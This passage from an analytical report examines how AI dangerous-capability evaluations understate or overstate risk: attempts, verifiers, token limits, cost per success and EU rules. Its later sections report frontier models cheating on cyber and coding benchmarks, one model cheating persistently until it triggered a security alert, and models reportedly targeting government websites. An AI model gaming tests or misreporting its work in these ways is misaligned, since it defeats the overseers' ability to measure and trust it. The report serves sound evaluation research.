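Cutts and colleagues also asked whether calculations could have replaced the laboratory. They applied 12 computational scores to 1,441 strands from the third round for myoglobin and measured how often each score ranked a strand that bound above one that did not, which would happen half the time by chance. Ten of the scores did this 36 to 52 percent of the time, which is about chance or worse. The other two reached 73 and 76 percent, but they measured only how well a strand folds and did not include the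 protein. They could therefore remove poor strands but not identify what made a strand fit myoglobin.

This comparison covers one protein and a class of molecules for which predictors have little training data. The agents had also already selected the strands, which may have removed some obvious failures that a predictor could have caught. Calculations are sometimes right. In *MDForge* (2026), an agent designed its own simulations and used them to search a library of compounds for one that would bind to a small, barrel-shaped host molecule. A laboratory measurement confirmed that the compound it chose bound extremely tightly. This single result shows that such a search can work, but not how often it does.

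Cutts and colleagues chose aptamers because they are unusually quick and cheap to test. A round took about ten days and cost $1 to $3 per strand, whereas a round for proteins takes three to six weeks. By comparison, the proof-writing system VERITAS completed up to ten rounds of search for less than a cent per theorem. Laboratory testing limits successive revisions more than parallel attempts. Aptamer researchers can test a thousand candidates at once, but they could complete only about 36 rounds in a year of continuous work.

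Laboratory results can also contain errors. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experimental feedback as typically slower, noisier and more expensive than computational scoring. It also warns that biased feedback does more damage in a long loop because it can affect many later decisions. A person with only a computer avoids the expense and delay of a laboratory, but their list of predictions may contain no working molecule.

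### How developers test chemical risk

Developers' tests of chemical risk look very different from these experiments. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Beam, an open-weight model that the company released in November 2026. The test had 408 multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to chemical threats, each with four options. The questions were "zero-shot", meaning that the model saw no worked examples. The software compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer, so the model did not write one.

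Beam chose the right answer 62.4 percent of the time, about what a model would score if it knew half of the answers and guessed the rest. The other open-weight models in the comparison scored between 58.6 and 78.2 percent. Reflection AI states that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate operational capability, since the test does not measure whether a model can use its knowledge in a multi-step task. The company also considered an outside evaluation and the practical barriers to misuse, and rated Beam's chemical risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase over comparable open-weight models.

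Repeated attempts would add little to such a test, because a model could find every answer within four tries by going through the options in turn. Measuring the benefit of a verifier loop requires tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as plans or designs.

Reflection AI's biology tests include a set of ten computer-based design tasks of that kind. Beam could run code, and a program checked each result against four requirements. Beam succeeded in 82.1 percent of its completed attempts and solved each of the ten tasks at least once in three tries. The chemistry section has no comparable measure of what extra attempts would add.

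Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also scores the fields differently. It uses pass@10 for practical cybersecurity tasks, on the grounds that real attackers have "multiple opportunities". For chemical and biological tests, it reports average scores, which suit multiple-choice questions. But the report concentrates on biology and covers chemistry through a public set of these questions, so it contains little evidence about what a persistent user with chemistry software could do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) likewise gives priority to biological threats and includes chemical ones for completeness. It acknowledges that measuring how much a model helps people would be more direct than its automated tests.

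Some of this caution is justified. Bengio and colleagues explain that studying how AI assists with weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, and that publishing the results could itself be dangerous. Researchers often study harmless substitutes instead, such as pharmaceutical synthesis. Developers also withhold some results, so public reports may not cover everything they have tested.

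Bengio and colleagues find that chemical risk evaluations have received less attention than biological ones, and that it is unclear whether evaluations in either field underestimate or overestimate the risk. One reason is that most tests examine a single tool, while a real user might combine several. A multiple-choice score could understate what a model can do with planning software and many attempts. It could also overstate the danger, because a person with the right information must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult laboratory work.

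## When evaluations without verifier loops understate capability

A test score understates a model's capability if the people who might misuse the model could succeed more often than the testers did. The size of this bias is the difference between two success rates:

understatement = success rate under a realistic actor's conditions − success rate under the test's conditions

The conditions include the number and length of attempts, the tools, and any means of checking the results. Suppose a model solves 4 percent of a set of tasks in a test that allows one attempt, while a plausible attacker with a test suite and 50 attempts would solve 30 percent. The score understates what that attacker could do by 26 percentage points, though it may be about right for someone who gets only one attempt. If an actor using the model would solve fewer tasks than the model solved in the test, the test overstates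 what that actor could do.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task proves a system can do at least that much. Failure only shows that the system did not succeed under the test's conditions.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed ways to improve a model after training, including tools, scaffolds and methods of choosing among several answers. It expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The models are long out of date, and the review did not isolate the effect of verifiers. But even before today's agents, it gave evaluators a reason not to treat a model's score without these additions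 as the limit of what users could get from it.

### When the gap is large

The argument that single-attempt tests badly understate risk assumes five things: a cheap verifier exists outside the test, the actor can make repeated attempts, the actor can pay for them, the model's single-attempt success rate is low but above zero, and the test did not include a loop of repeated attempts checked by a verifier.

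If no verifier exists, the actor has no reliable way to pick out the right answer, so extra attempts help only as much as a weaker selection method, such as majority voting, allows. If a verifier exists but is faulty, an evaluation without one still understates capability, but by less than if the verifier were perfect. With the 2 percent false-positive rate and 1 percent success rate per attempt used earlier, an actor's success levels off at 34 percent however many attempts they make.

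A single-attempt score is the right kind of measure when attempts cannot be repeated. Wei and colleagues set the number of attempts to one in their model of attacks on systems that cannot be reset. The score may still be too low, because an attacker can first improve the agent on similar targets.

Money limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an actor with $1,000 who pays $40 per attempt gets 25 attempts and a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At $4 per attempt, the same budget buys 250 attempts and a 92 percent chance. An evaluation can therefore become outdated when prices fall, even if the model doesn't change.

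The single-attempt success rate also affects how much an evaluation understates capability, though less obviously. The table assumes a perfect verifier, independent attempts and a test that allowed only one attempt.

| Single-attempt success rate | Understatement if the actor has 10 attempts | Understatement if the actor has 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.1% | 0.9 points | 9.4 points |
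| 1% | 8.6 points | 62 points |
| 5% | 35 points | 94 points |
| 20% | 69 points | 80 points |
| 50% | 50 points | 50 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 5 points |

Repeated attempts don't help a model that never succeeds at a task, and they add little for one that nearly always succeeds, so the gap between single-attempt and repeated-attempt success rates first widens and then closes as successive models improve. Repeated attempts can therefore give early warning of a capability. A model with a 0.1 percent success rate will almost certainly fail a single-attempt test, but it has nearly a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

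Finally, a test that already includes a verifier loop like the actor's does not understate capability for lack of one. Many cybersecurity evaluations now include at least part of such a loop.

### What published evaluations allow

Wei and colleagues list how many attempts seven earlier cybersecurity evaluations counted. The Future of Life Institute collected similar details for companies' 2025 models. The table combines the two.

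| Evaluation | Attempts per task |
|---|---|
| InterCode benchmark, 2023 | No repeated attempts |
| NYU CTF benchmark, 2024 | 5 |
| Cybench benchmark, 2024 | 3 |
| OpenAI's o1, tested by the US and UK governments, 2024 | 10 |
| EnIGMA agent, 2025 | No repeated attempts |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 30 |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | 12 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 10 to 50 |

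By 2025, the three leading American developers had stopped judging cyber capability on single attempts. Some cyber tests from 2026 also allowed repeated attempts, including Meta's and AISI's, which allowed ten. Practice is less consistent outside cybersecurity. Reflection AI, for example, allowed repeated attempts in biology but not in chemistry.

Ten or twelve attempts may still be far fewer than an attacker would make. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has only an 11 percent chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. None of the seven evaluations on Wei and colleagues' list measured what an attacker could gain by improving the agent itself.

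The government test of o1 shows how much scores can depend on the number of attempts counted. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes, reported results on the 40 Cybench challenges with one attempt and with ten. With ten attempts, o1's score rose from 35 to 45 percent, and the best comparison model's rose from 30 to 35 percent. This doubled o1's lead from 5 to 10 percentage points, although the increase amounts to only two challenges.

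The institutes also sensibly gave the agent a verifier only where a user would have one too. On most tasks, submitting an answer ended the run. Where a user could easily tell whether the agent had succeeded, the agent could continue until it found a correct solution or ran out of time. The institutes still warned that their results might understate o1's capability, because they had spent much less on each task than a person's labour would have cost.

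Many developers disclose much less. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation in the reports on 2025 models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have done elicitation work they did not publish, but outsiders cannot tell how far to trust a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried.

Safeguards can also hide an ability. A model that refuses to answer scores zero even if it could have answered correctly, and repeating the attempts mainly measures how consistently it refuses. Testing a model with its safeguards shows how well they work, but measuring what someone could do after getting around them requires a test without them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely tested a model both ways.

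### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried to close most of these gaps before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it, so researchers further trained copies of gpt-oss to stop them refusing requests and to make them as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed a technically skilled adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. In the tests, the models could browse the web, use command-line tools and make repeated attempts.

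In biology, the extra training raised scores on many benchmarks, including one where the released version had scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level.

In cybersecurity, the modified model did slightly better on professional capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to weaknesses not specific to security, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

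This result is compatible with the finding by Wei and colleagues that less than $36 of computing could raise a model's success rate by more than 40 percent. Their model already solved 58 percent of its tasks, which came from a high school competition, so it had many near-successes that repeated attempts could turn into successes, whereas gpt-oss had none on the simulated networks. Both results fit the table of gaps, where understatement is small when the single-attempt success rate is close to zero.

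Some of the extra methods also lacked a verifier. In one, the model proposed several next steps and chose among them itself, which improved results only slightly. In another, several copies of the model answered a multiple-choice biology question and the most common answer was used, which did not help. Neither result shows what the model could have done with a reliable external verifier.

The capture-the-flag challenges had such a check, and success on them kept rising with more attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They judged that number feasible for a well-funded actor working in a sandbox, but likely to deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The worst case therefore depends on whether an attacker can fail hundreds of times against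 the target, so it can't be summarized in a single score.

### How a token limit shortens the time horizon

A limit on the length of each attempt can also hide much of a model's ability. In July 2026, AISI measured this effect with the 80 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

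A token limit affects long tasks most. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time a person would need, and found that longer tasks generally took more tokens. Tasks that take a person a minute take an agent thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks take millions, and week-long tasks take billions. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would therefore record a failure for all of these models, including those that can complete the range with a larger budget.

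The token limit also affects estimates of how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower limit, that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60 percent steeper, time horizons would double about every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold a year instead of sixfold. This conversion is only a rough guide because the two estimates cover different periods.

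These results are limited because human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model, and individual tasks varied widely around the trend. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. But the difference between 2 and 14 hours is large enough that a company whose safeguards start at an eight-hour horizon would apply them under one token limit and not the other.

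### Why a larger budget is not the same as a verifier

The rise from 2 to 14 hours measures the effect of a larger token budget, not of adding a verifier. If the runs behind the estimates gave correctness feedback, as AISI's other cyber runs did, a verifier was present at both budgets.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an evaluator measures a model's success rate under all four combinations.

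| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 20% | 30% |
| Verifier | 25% | 60% |

The larger budget adds 10 percentage points without a verifier and 35 with one. A published score of 25 percent, from a test with a verifier and a small budget, would be 35 points too low for an attacker with both a verifier and a large budget. It would be only 5 points too low for an attacker with the large budget alone, and 5 points too high for one with neither.

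Nobody has published this four-way comparison for cybersecurity, so evaluators do not know how much of the gain from longer runs an attacker would keep without clear feedback.

### Curves and plateaus

AISI's main recommendation is to report how success changes with the budget instead of giving a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on capability. Readers can also use the curve to find the success rate at the budget of the actor they are worried about. Publishing one curve with correctness feedback and another without it would let them account for whether that actor has a verifier.

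AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving. This is hard to judge from the end of a run. Suppose a model gains five percentage points each time its token budget doubles. It gains only about 0.3 points between 48 million and 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who looks only at that stretch might conclude that results have stopped improving, even though going from 50 million to 100 million would add another five points. Evaluators should therefore compare results across doublings of the budget. Even then, five points on a set of 78 tasks is only about four tasks, and chance can easily hide or create a difference of that size.

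A curve may also flatten in a test without a verifier but keep rising for an attacker who has one. On Humanity's Last Exam, models without feedback usually got stuck repeating an answer, and feedback made this less common.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which suits cases where money is the attacker's main constraint. Its *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two results for a leading model.

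| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty use of cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The success rates look low, but many criminals could afford either amount. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved.

Spending the average cost of a success does not guarantee one, however. In the first case, an attacker who spends $224 still has about a 36 percent chance that every run fails. A 95 percent chance of success would require about 175 runs, or roughly $670. The estimates may also rest on very few successes. The 4.16 percent rate, for example, could come from one success in 24 runs. If that was the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 21 percent, and the cost per success anywhere from about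 $190 to $38,000.

Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can try many targets, retry with little consequence and need only an occasional success. It is much less useful for an operation against one well-defended system. A single failure there may alert the defenders, so the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts matters more than the cost. Costs may also be higher for an unskilled attacker who cannot reproduce the evaluator's software, or lower for a skilled one with better tools.

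If a model never succeeds, the measure is undefined. Irregular suggests that evaluators then report how much they spent before giving up, since failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after spending $2. Because prices fall, Irregular also proposes reporting token counts so readers can recalculate the cost later.

### Forecasts from cheaper runs

Long runs and hundreds of attempts are expensive, so evaluators would like to predict their results from a smaller test. AISI is developing ways to do this but still lists it as an open question. OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts was a forecast of this kind, and it depends on the fitted curve holding well beyond the number of attempts the researchers made. Singh and Singh proved that a limited number of attempts per task generally cannot determine the success rate for a much larger number, which is a reason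 for caution about such forecasts.

A related problem is that a model may behave well in a test with thousands of requests and still do something harmful once it receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to predict this from a small sample of requests. For each request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with sample size, and extend the pattern to larger numbers of requests. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

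The method is useful here because it measures success on the most vulnerable requests instead of the average. An attacker who can choose among many targets also wants the easiest one. Suppose a model succeeds 0.01 percent of the time against most targets but 5 percent of the time against one target in a thousand. At the average rate of about 0.015 percent, an attacker would need thousands of attempts, but one who could recognise the weak targets would need only about 20.

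But the forecasts cover many different requests, whereas a verifier loop makes many attempts at the same task. They also assume that later requests resemble those in the sample, which may not be true if a misuser searches for weak points or revises each attempt after feedback. A forecast can help an evaluator decide which longer tests to fund, but it is weak grounds for ruling out a dangerous ability.

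### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a demanding standard for elicitation. Under its glossary, elicitation should allow accurate measurement of the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". That comes close to measuring success under a realistic actor's conditions. Companies should also document how a test environment differs from real use and, where appropriate, give testers the model version with the fewest safeguards. They must have enough staff to find software bugs and refusals that may have lowered a score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

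The Code sets no minimum number of attempts or tokens and does not specify the resources of the misuse actor that a company should imitate. For model theft, it does describe one possible actor, a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. An evaluator who applied this description to misuse would consider Irregular's cost of $965 per success trivial.

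The Code also requires a safety margin. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies deciding whether a risk is acceptable must allow for uncertainties that include under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The companies choose the size of the margin, and AISI's results suggest that it may need to be large. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the difference between a 2-hour and a 14-hour horizon equals about 13 months of progress. The margin should be wider for software that an attacker can test privately than for chemistry, where checking a result requires a laboratory.

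The Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't follow it can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, and that the Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on whether they justify their elicitation methods as thorough enough. OpenAI received 90 percent, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75 percent each. Five companies received zero because nothing in their frameworks indicated that testing should match what a threat actor could do. Ten of the 12 scored 10 percent or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. After a model's release, those changes can widen the gap between its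 test results and what it can do in practice.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to. A framework that doesn't mention verifiers can also score highly. To judge whether a particular result is too low, an outsider would still need to know how many attempts the testers made, how long each attempt could run and what feedback the model received.

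### Testing without internet access

Security measures may be a new reason that evaluations understate capability. In October 2026, Anthropic restricted internet access for its internal evaluations after its models behaved dangerously, including by targeting government websites, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). That month, AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations. Testers have good reason to keep dangerous models away from real systems, but most attackers will have internet access.

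The best available evidence on the size of the effect comes from Wallace and colleagues, who found that it differs by field. Browsing was one of the main reasons their modified model improved in biology, but it hardly mattered in cybersecurity. There, the model did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress in only 4 percent. These figures describe a 2025 model that was poor at long tasks. Newer agents may make much better use of documentation, software packages and reports of recent flaws.

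A verifier loop can work without internet access. A capture-the-flag task or a cyber range can run on an isolated network, where the model still receives a signal when it succeeds and testers can reset the environment. The model does lose information that might raise its chance of success on each attempt. Testers can make up for some of this loss by installing tools in advance and providing offline copies of reference material.

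Internet access can also inflate a score. Solutions to many public challenges are online, and OpenAI had to block the websites that contained them. If scores fall after a company disconnects its tests from the internet, the model could have lost legitimate help, or it could have lost the ability to look up the answers. To tell which, an evaluator could run newly written tasks with filtered internet access in a closely monitored environment, with an offline library, and with neither. If the scores with the offline library are about the same as with internet access, then replacing internet access with the library does little to understate capability. If they are not, the evaluator can use the measured difference to set part of the safety margin.

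## When evaluations with built-in verifiers overstate risk

An evaluation can also overstate risk, if the model succeeds more often in the test than it would for someone trying to misuse it. The verifier is often the cause, because it may exist only in the test or may accept answers that the model did not work out for itself. Other features of a test, such as using only tasks that have a solution, can inflate the score.

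### A clearer signal than the real task gives

In a capture-the-flag test, a program checks each flag the model submits and immediately returns the result. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic for tasks that have a verifier outside the test, such as running code or checking a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Humanity's Last Exam consists of such questions, so the score of about 50 percent that models reached with feedback overstates how well they would do for a user who cannot check answers.

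In cybersecurity, the usual reply is that attackers can tell when they have succeeded. Wei and colleagues give the example of deciphering a text, where a readable result confirms success. This reply is convincing for the final goal of many attacks, but less so for intermediate steps, since an intruder may not know whether a newly reached machine will help them reach that goal. AISI avoided part of this problem by telling models only whether they had completed the whole task. The reply mostly fails in chemistry, because confirming success requires a laboratory.

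### Credit for answers that nobody could pick out

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the "generation-verification gap" as pass@k minus the success rate when a single answer is selected. For a user who must choose one answer, pass@k overstates the success rate by this gap.

Suppose a treasure hunt has 100 boxes. Each box has a padlock that opens with a word, and a riddle that hints at that word. A model writes ten answers to every riddle.

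| Riddles | Right answers among the ten | Most common answer | Solved with one try, on average | Solved by choosing the most common answer | Solved under pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | Right | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 1 | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 100** | | | **20** | **40** | **80** |

The same model scores 20, 40 or 80 percent, depending on how a player uses it. A player standing beside the boxes can try all ten words on each one and will open 80 boxes. A player who must mail in a single answer for each box can send the model's most common one and will get 40 right. A player who asks the model only once per box will get 20 right. For the player who mails in answers, pass@10 is 40 points too high and the one-try score is 20 points too low.

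*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports a similar gap in programming. The researchers collected 500 programs per task and used a method called CodeT to choose among them, based on tests that a model had written. The table also gives the best result any method could have achieved with the same test results.

| Benchmark | Correct program chosen | Best possible choice from the same test results | At least one correct program |
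|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

On BigCodeBench, coverage was 25.6 points higher than the success rate after selection. A better selection method could have recovered 7.0 of those points. Recovering the other 18.6 would have required better tests, because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the existing ones.

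Bay and Yearick argue that reliable verifiers are the exception, so the score after selection usually shows what a system will deliver.

However, a misuser who can privately test every candidate doesn't have to choose one, so pass@k is the right score. This applies to much software that an attacker can run at home. Pass@k is less suitable when each trial is expensive. A chemist who can test only 20 of 500 candidates, only one of which works, has a 4 percent chance of including it if they choose at random.

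### A solution that is known to exist

Test designers usually make sure that every task has a solution. Wei and colleagues, for example, removed ten unsolvable tasks from their set of 100 high school competition problems. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by contrast, deliberately uses tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions.

Someone looking for an unknown software flaw has no guarantee that there is one. Suppose a model finds a flaw in 40 percent of the programs that contain one, but only one program in 20 does. Across all programs its success rate is 2 percent, and each find costs about 20 times as much as in a test where every program has a flaw. The searcher must also decide when to give up, and such a test doesn't measure that ability.

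Models may lack the ability to recognise that a task is impossible. The chemistry agents in MolDesignBench often failed to notice when a set of requirements was impossible to meet. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that a setup error had made unsolvable. The model tried to cheat instead of stopping, and was so persistent that it triggered a security alert.

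The objection is weaker when an attacker can choose among many targets and needs only one to be vulnerable. AISI's Zero Energy range is also evidence against it, because AISI had not deliberately left a route through the network, yet both Astra models found one in every completed run. The objection is stronger for a single well-secured target, or for a chemical design problem that may have no answer.

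### Targets that do not reset

A tester can restore a simulated network after each failed attack, but on a real network a failed attack may lock an account or alert staff. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time on ranges without active defenders. It proposes adding AI agents that watch for intrusions, strengthen the network and respond during the attack. It compares the attacker's results on the same scenarios with and without these defenders, which gives an estimate of how much an undefended range overstates success. Defending agents will also improve as models do, so a range with fixed defences could become less realistic over time.

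Attackers can get around some of these limits by practising on a copy. They may also find many identical targets, which Wei and colleagues treat as equivalent to resetting one. Suppose each attack has a 5 percent chance of success and every target allows only one attempt. A criminal with 20 identical targets has a 64 percent chance of breaking into at least one of them, but the chance of breaking into any particular one is still 5 percent. Pass@20 is therefore a suitable measure for a criminal who will accept any victim, provided the targets do not warn each other, but it is nearly 13 times too high for an attack on one chosen organisation.

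### The Dreadnode study of cheating

A verifier can also accept an answer that the model obtained by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. AISI points out that the word need not imply deceptive intent.

In July 2026, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode published *Every Model Cheats*, the most detailed study of cheating on cyber tasks. They tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Each model attempted every task once under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating, the second set prohibited it, and the third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

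The researchers audited all 1,518 runs with a language-model judge, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer who settled the remaining disagreements. They excluded 23 runs because one model ended them without making a real attempt.

| Instructions | Passes | Passes that involved cheating | Pass rate | Pass rate without cheating | Runs with any attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
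| Rule | 204 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Strict rule | 185 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Under baseline conditions, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. Not counting those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 percent. All but one of the models cheated or tried to, and the other passed no tasks under those conditions.

The gap of 15 points probably exaggerates how much cheating inflated the scores. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it legitimately if it had kept trying, but the lower figure counts the task as unsolved. When the instructions included a rule, clean passes rose by 8 to 10 points in the four models the table covers. These are four of the five models whose baseline scores had seemed most inflated. The table omits the fifth, Grok 4.20, because it made no valid attempts under the ordinary rule.

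| Model | Baseline passes | Clean passes at baseline | Clean passes with the rule | Clean passes with the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's baseline score as inflated fivefold, because only two of its ten passes were clean. With a rule against cheating, the model solved seven to nine tasks legitimately, so its original score was not far from its real ability. Across all 22 models, the baseline pass rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the clean pass rate under the strict rule.

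The averages are more reliable than the results for individual models, because each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions. Even without cheating, a task's outcome changed between conditions 18.9 percent of the time. The researchers therefore caution against drawing conclusions from a difference of four tasks or fewer.

What should count as cheating is also debatable when the instructions contain no rule. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in one comparison of cyber ranges because a capable human attacker would have it. Reading a software manual is then part of the ability being tested. Finding the published answer to an old competition puzzle is different, because an attacker facing a new target would have no published answer to find.

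### Why earlier audits found less cheating

CAISI had earlier searched its own records and found successful cheating in only 0.3 percent of its Cybench runs. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an April 2026 audit in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4 percent, involved cheating. Their own figure of 37.1 percent is not directly comparable with CAISI's, because CAISI divided by all runs, including failures. Calculated the same way, the Dreadnode baseline figure is 15.4 percent, about 50 times CAISI's.

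The choice of tasks cannot explain such a large difference. CAISI used all 40 Cybench tasks and Dreadnode used 23 of them. Even if Dreadnode had included the other 17 and found no cheating on them, its rate would have been about 9 percent of runs, or 30 times CAISI's.

Dreadnode and CAISI defined cheating differently, which explains part of the difference between their rates, though nobody has measured how much. Dreadnode counted any attempt to look up an answer, even without confirmation that the model had found one, so some of the 78 passes may have been legitimate solutions. CAISI counted only solutions that people confirmed had resulted from cheating. It presents its rate as a lower bound because its search may have missed some cases.

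According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its Cybench instructions had not forbidden models to look up answers. CAISI's low rate therefore cannot be due to existing rules against cheating, which Kouremetis and colleagues suggest other evaluations may have had.

The models and their tools probably account for much of the remainder. CAISI found only four successful cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by older models such as GPT-4o. Most of Dreadnode's models were newer, and its software gave them dedicated web-search tools. A study that varied the models and tools separately could show how much each contributes.

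Results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the rules also strongly affect how often the model tries to cheat. In the Dreadnode study, it tried to cheat on 56.5 percent of tasks without a rule, 30.4 percent with one and 8.7 percent with the strict version. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate between the last two, 14.1 percent, for AISI's tests, where each task has rules.

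Cheating rates vary widely between sets of tasks, although task choice does not explain the difference on Cybench. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs at Scale AI, a company that builds AI benchmarks. In their comparison, they confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 68 percent of the tasks it passed on SWE-Bench Pro and 13 percent of those it passed on Terminal-Bench. *TensorBench* (2026) reports suspect behaviour in at most 1.5 percent of runs for five of the seven coding agents audited, and in 5.4 and 17.0 percent for the other two.

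Cheating rates can also differ sharply between models, so an evaluator cannot assume that an audit of one model applies to a newer one. On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found cheating on 73 percent of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed, 11 percent of those that Fable 5.1 passed and none of those that GPT-6 Astra passed. The set-ups were not identical, and the models did not all pass the same tasks. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67 percent.

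### How to score a run that involved cheating

Evaluators can count a cheated run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. This choice can matter more than anything else in the test. The evaluation group METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time.

| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
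|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts these runs as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it may be unable to do, while counting them as failures assumes it can't do work it never seriously attempted. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The best remedy is to fix the test and run it again, but evaluators may not have time to do so before a release.

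### Auditing runs

A pass rate does not show how a model passed, so evaluators need to examine the record of each run. CAISI recommends having several language models flag suspicious runs and having people check the flagged runs. Its reviewers worked better when they received the intended solution and examples of both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Asking the tested model is not a good substitute for this review, because models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

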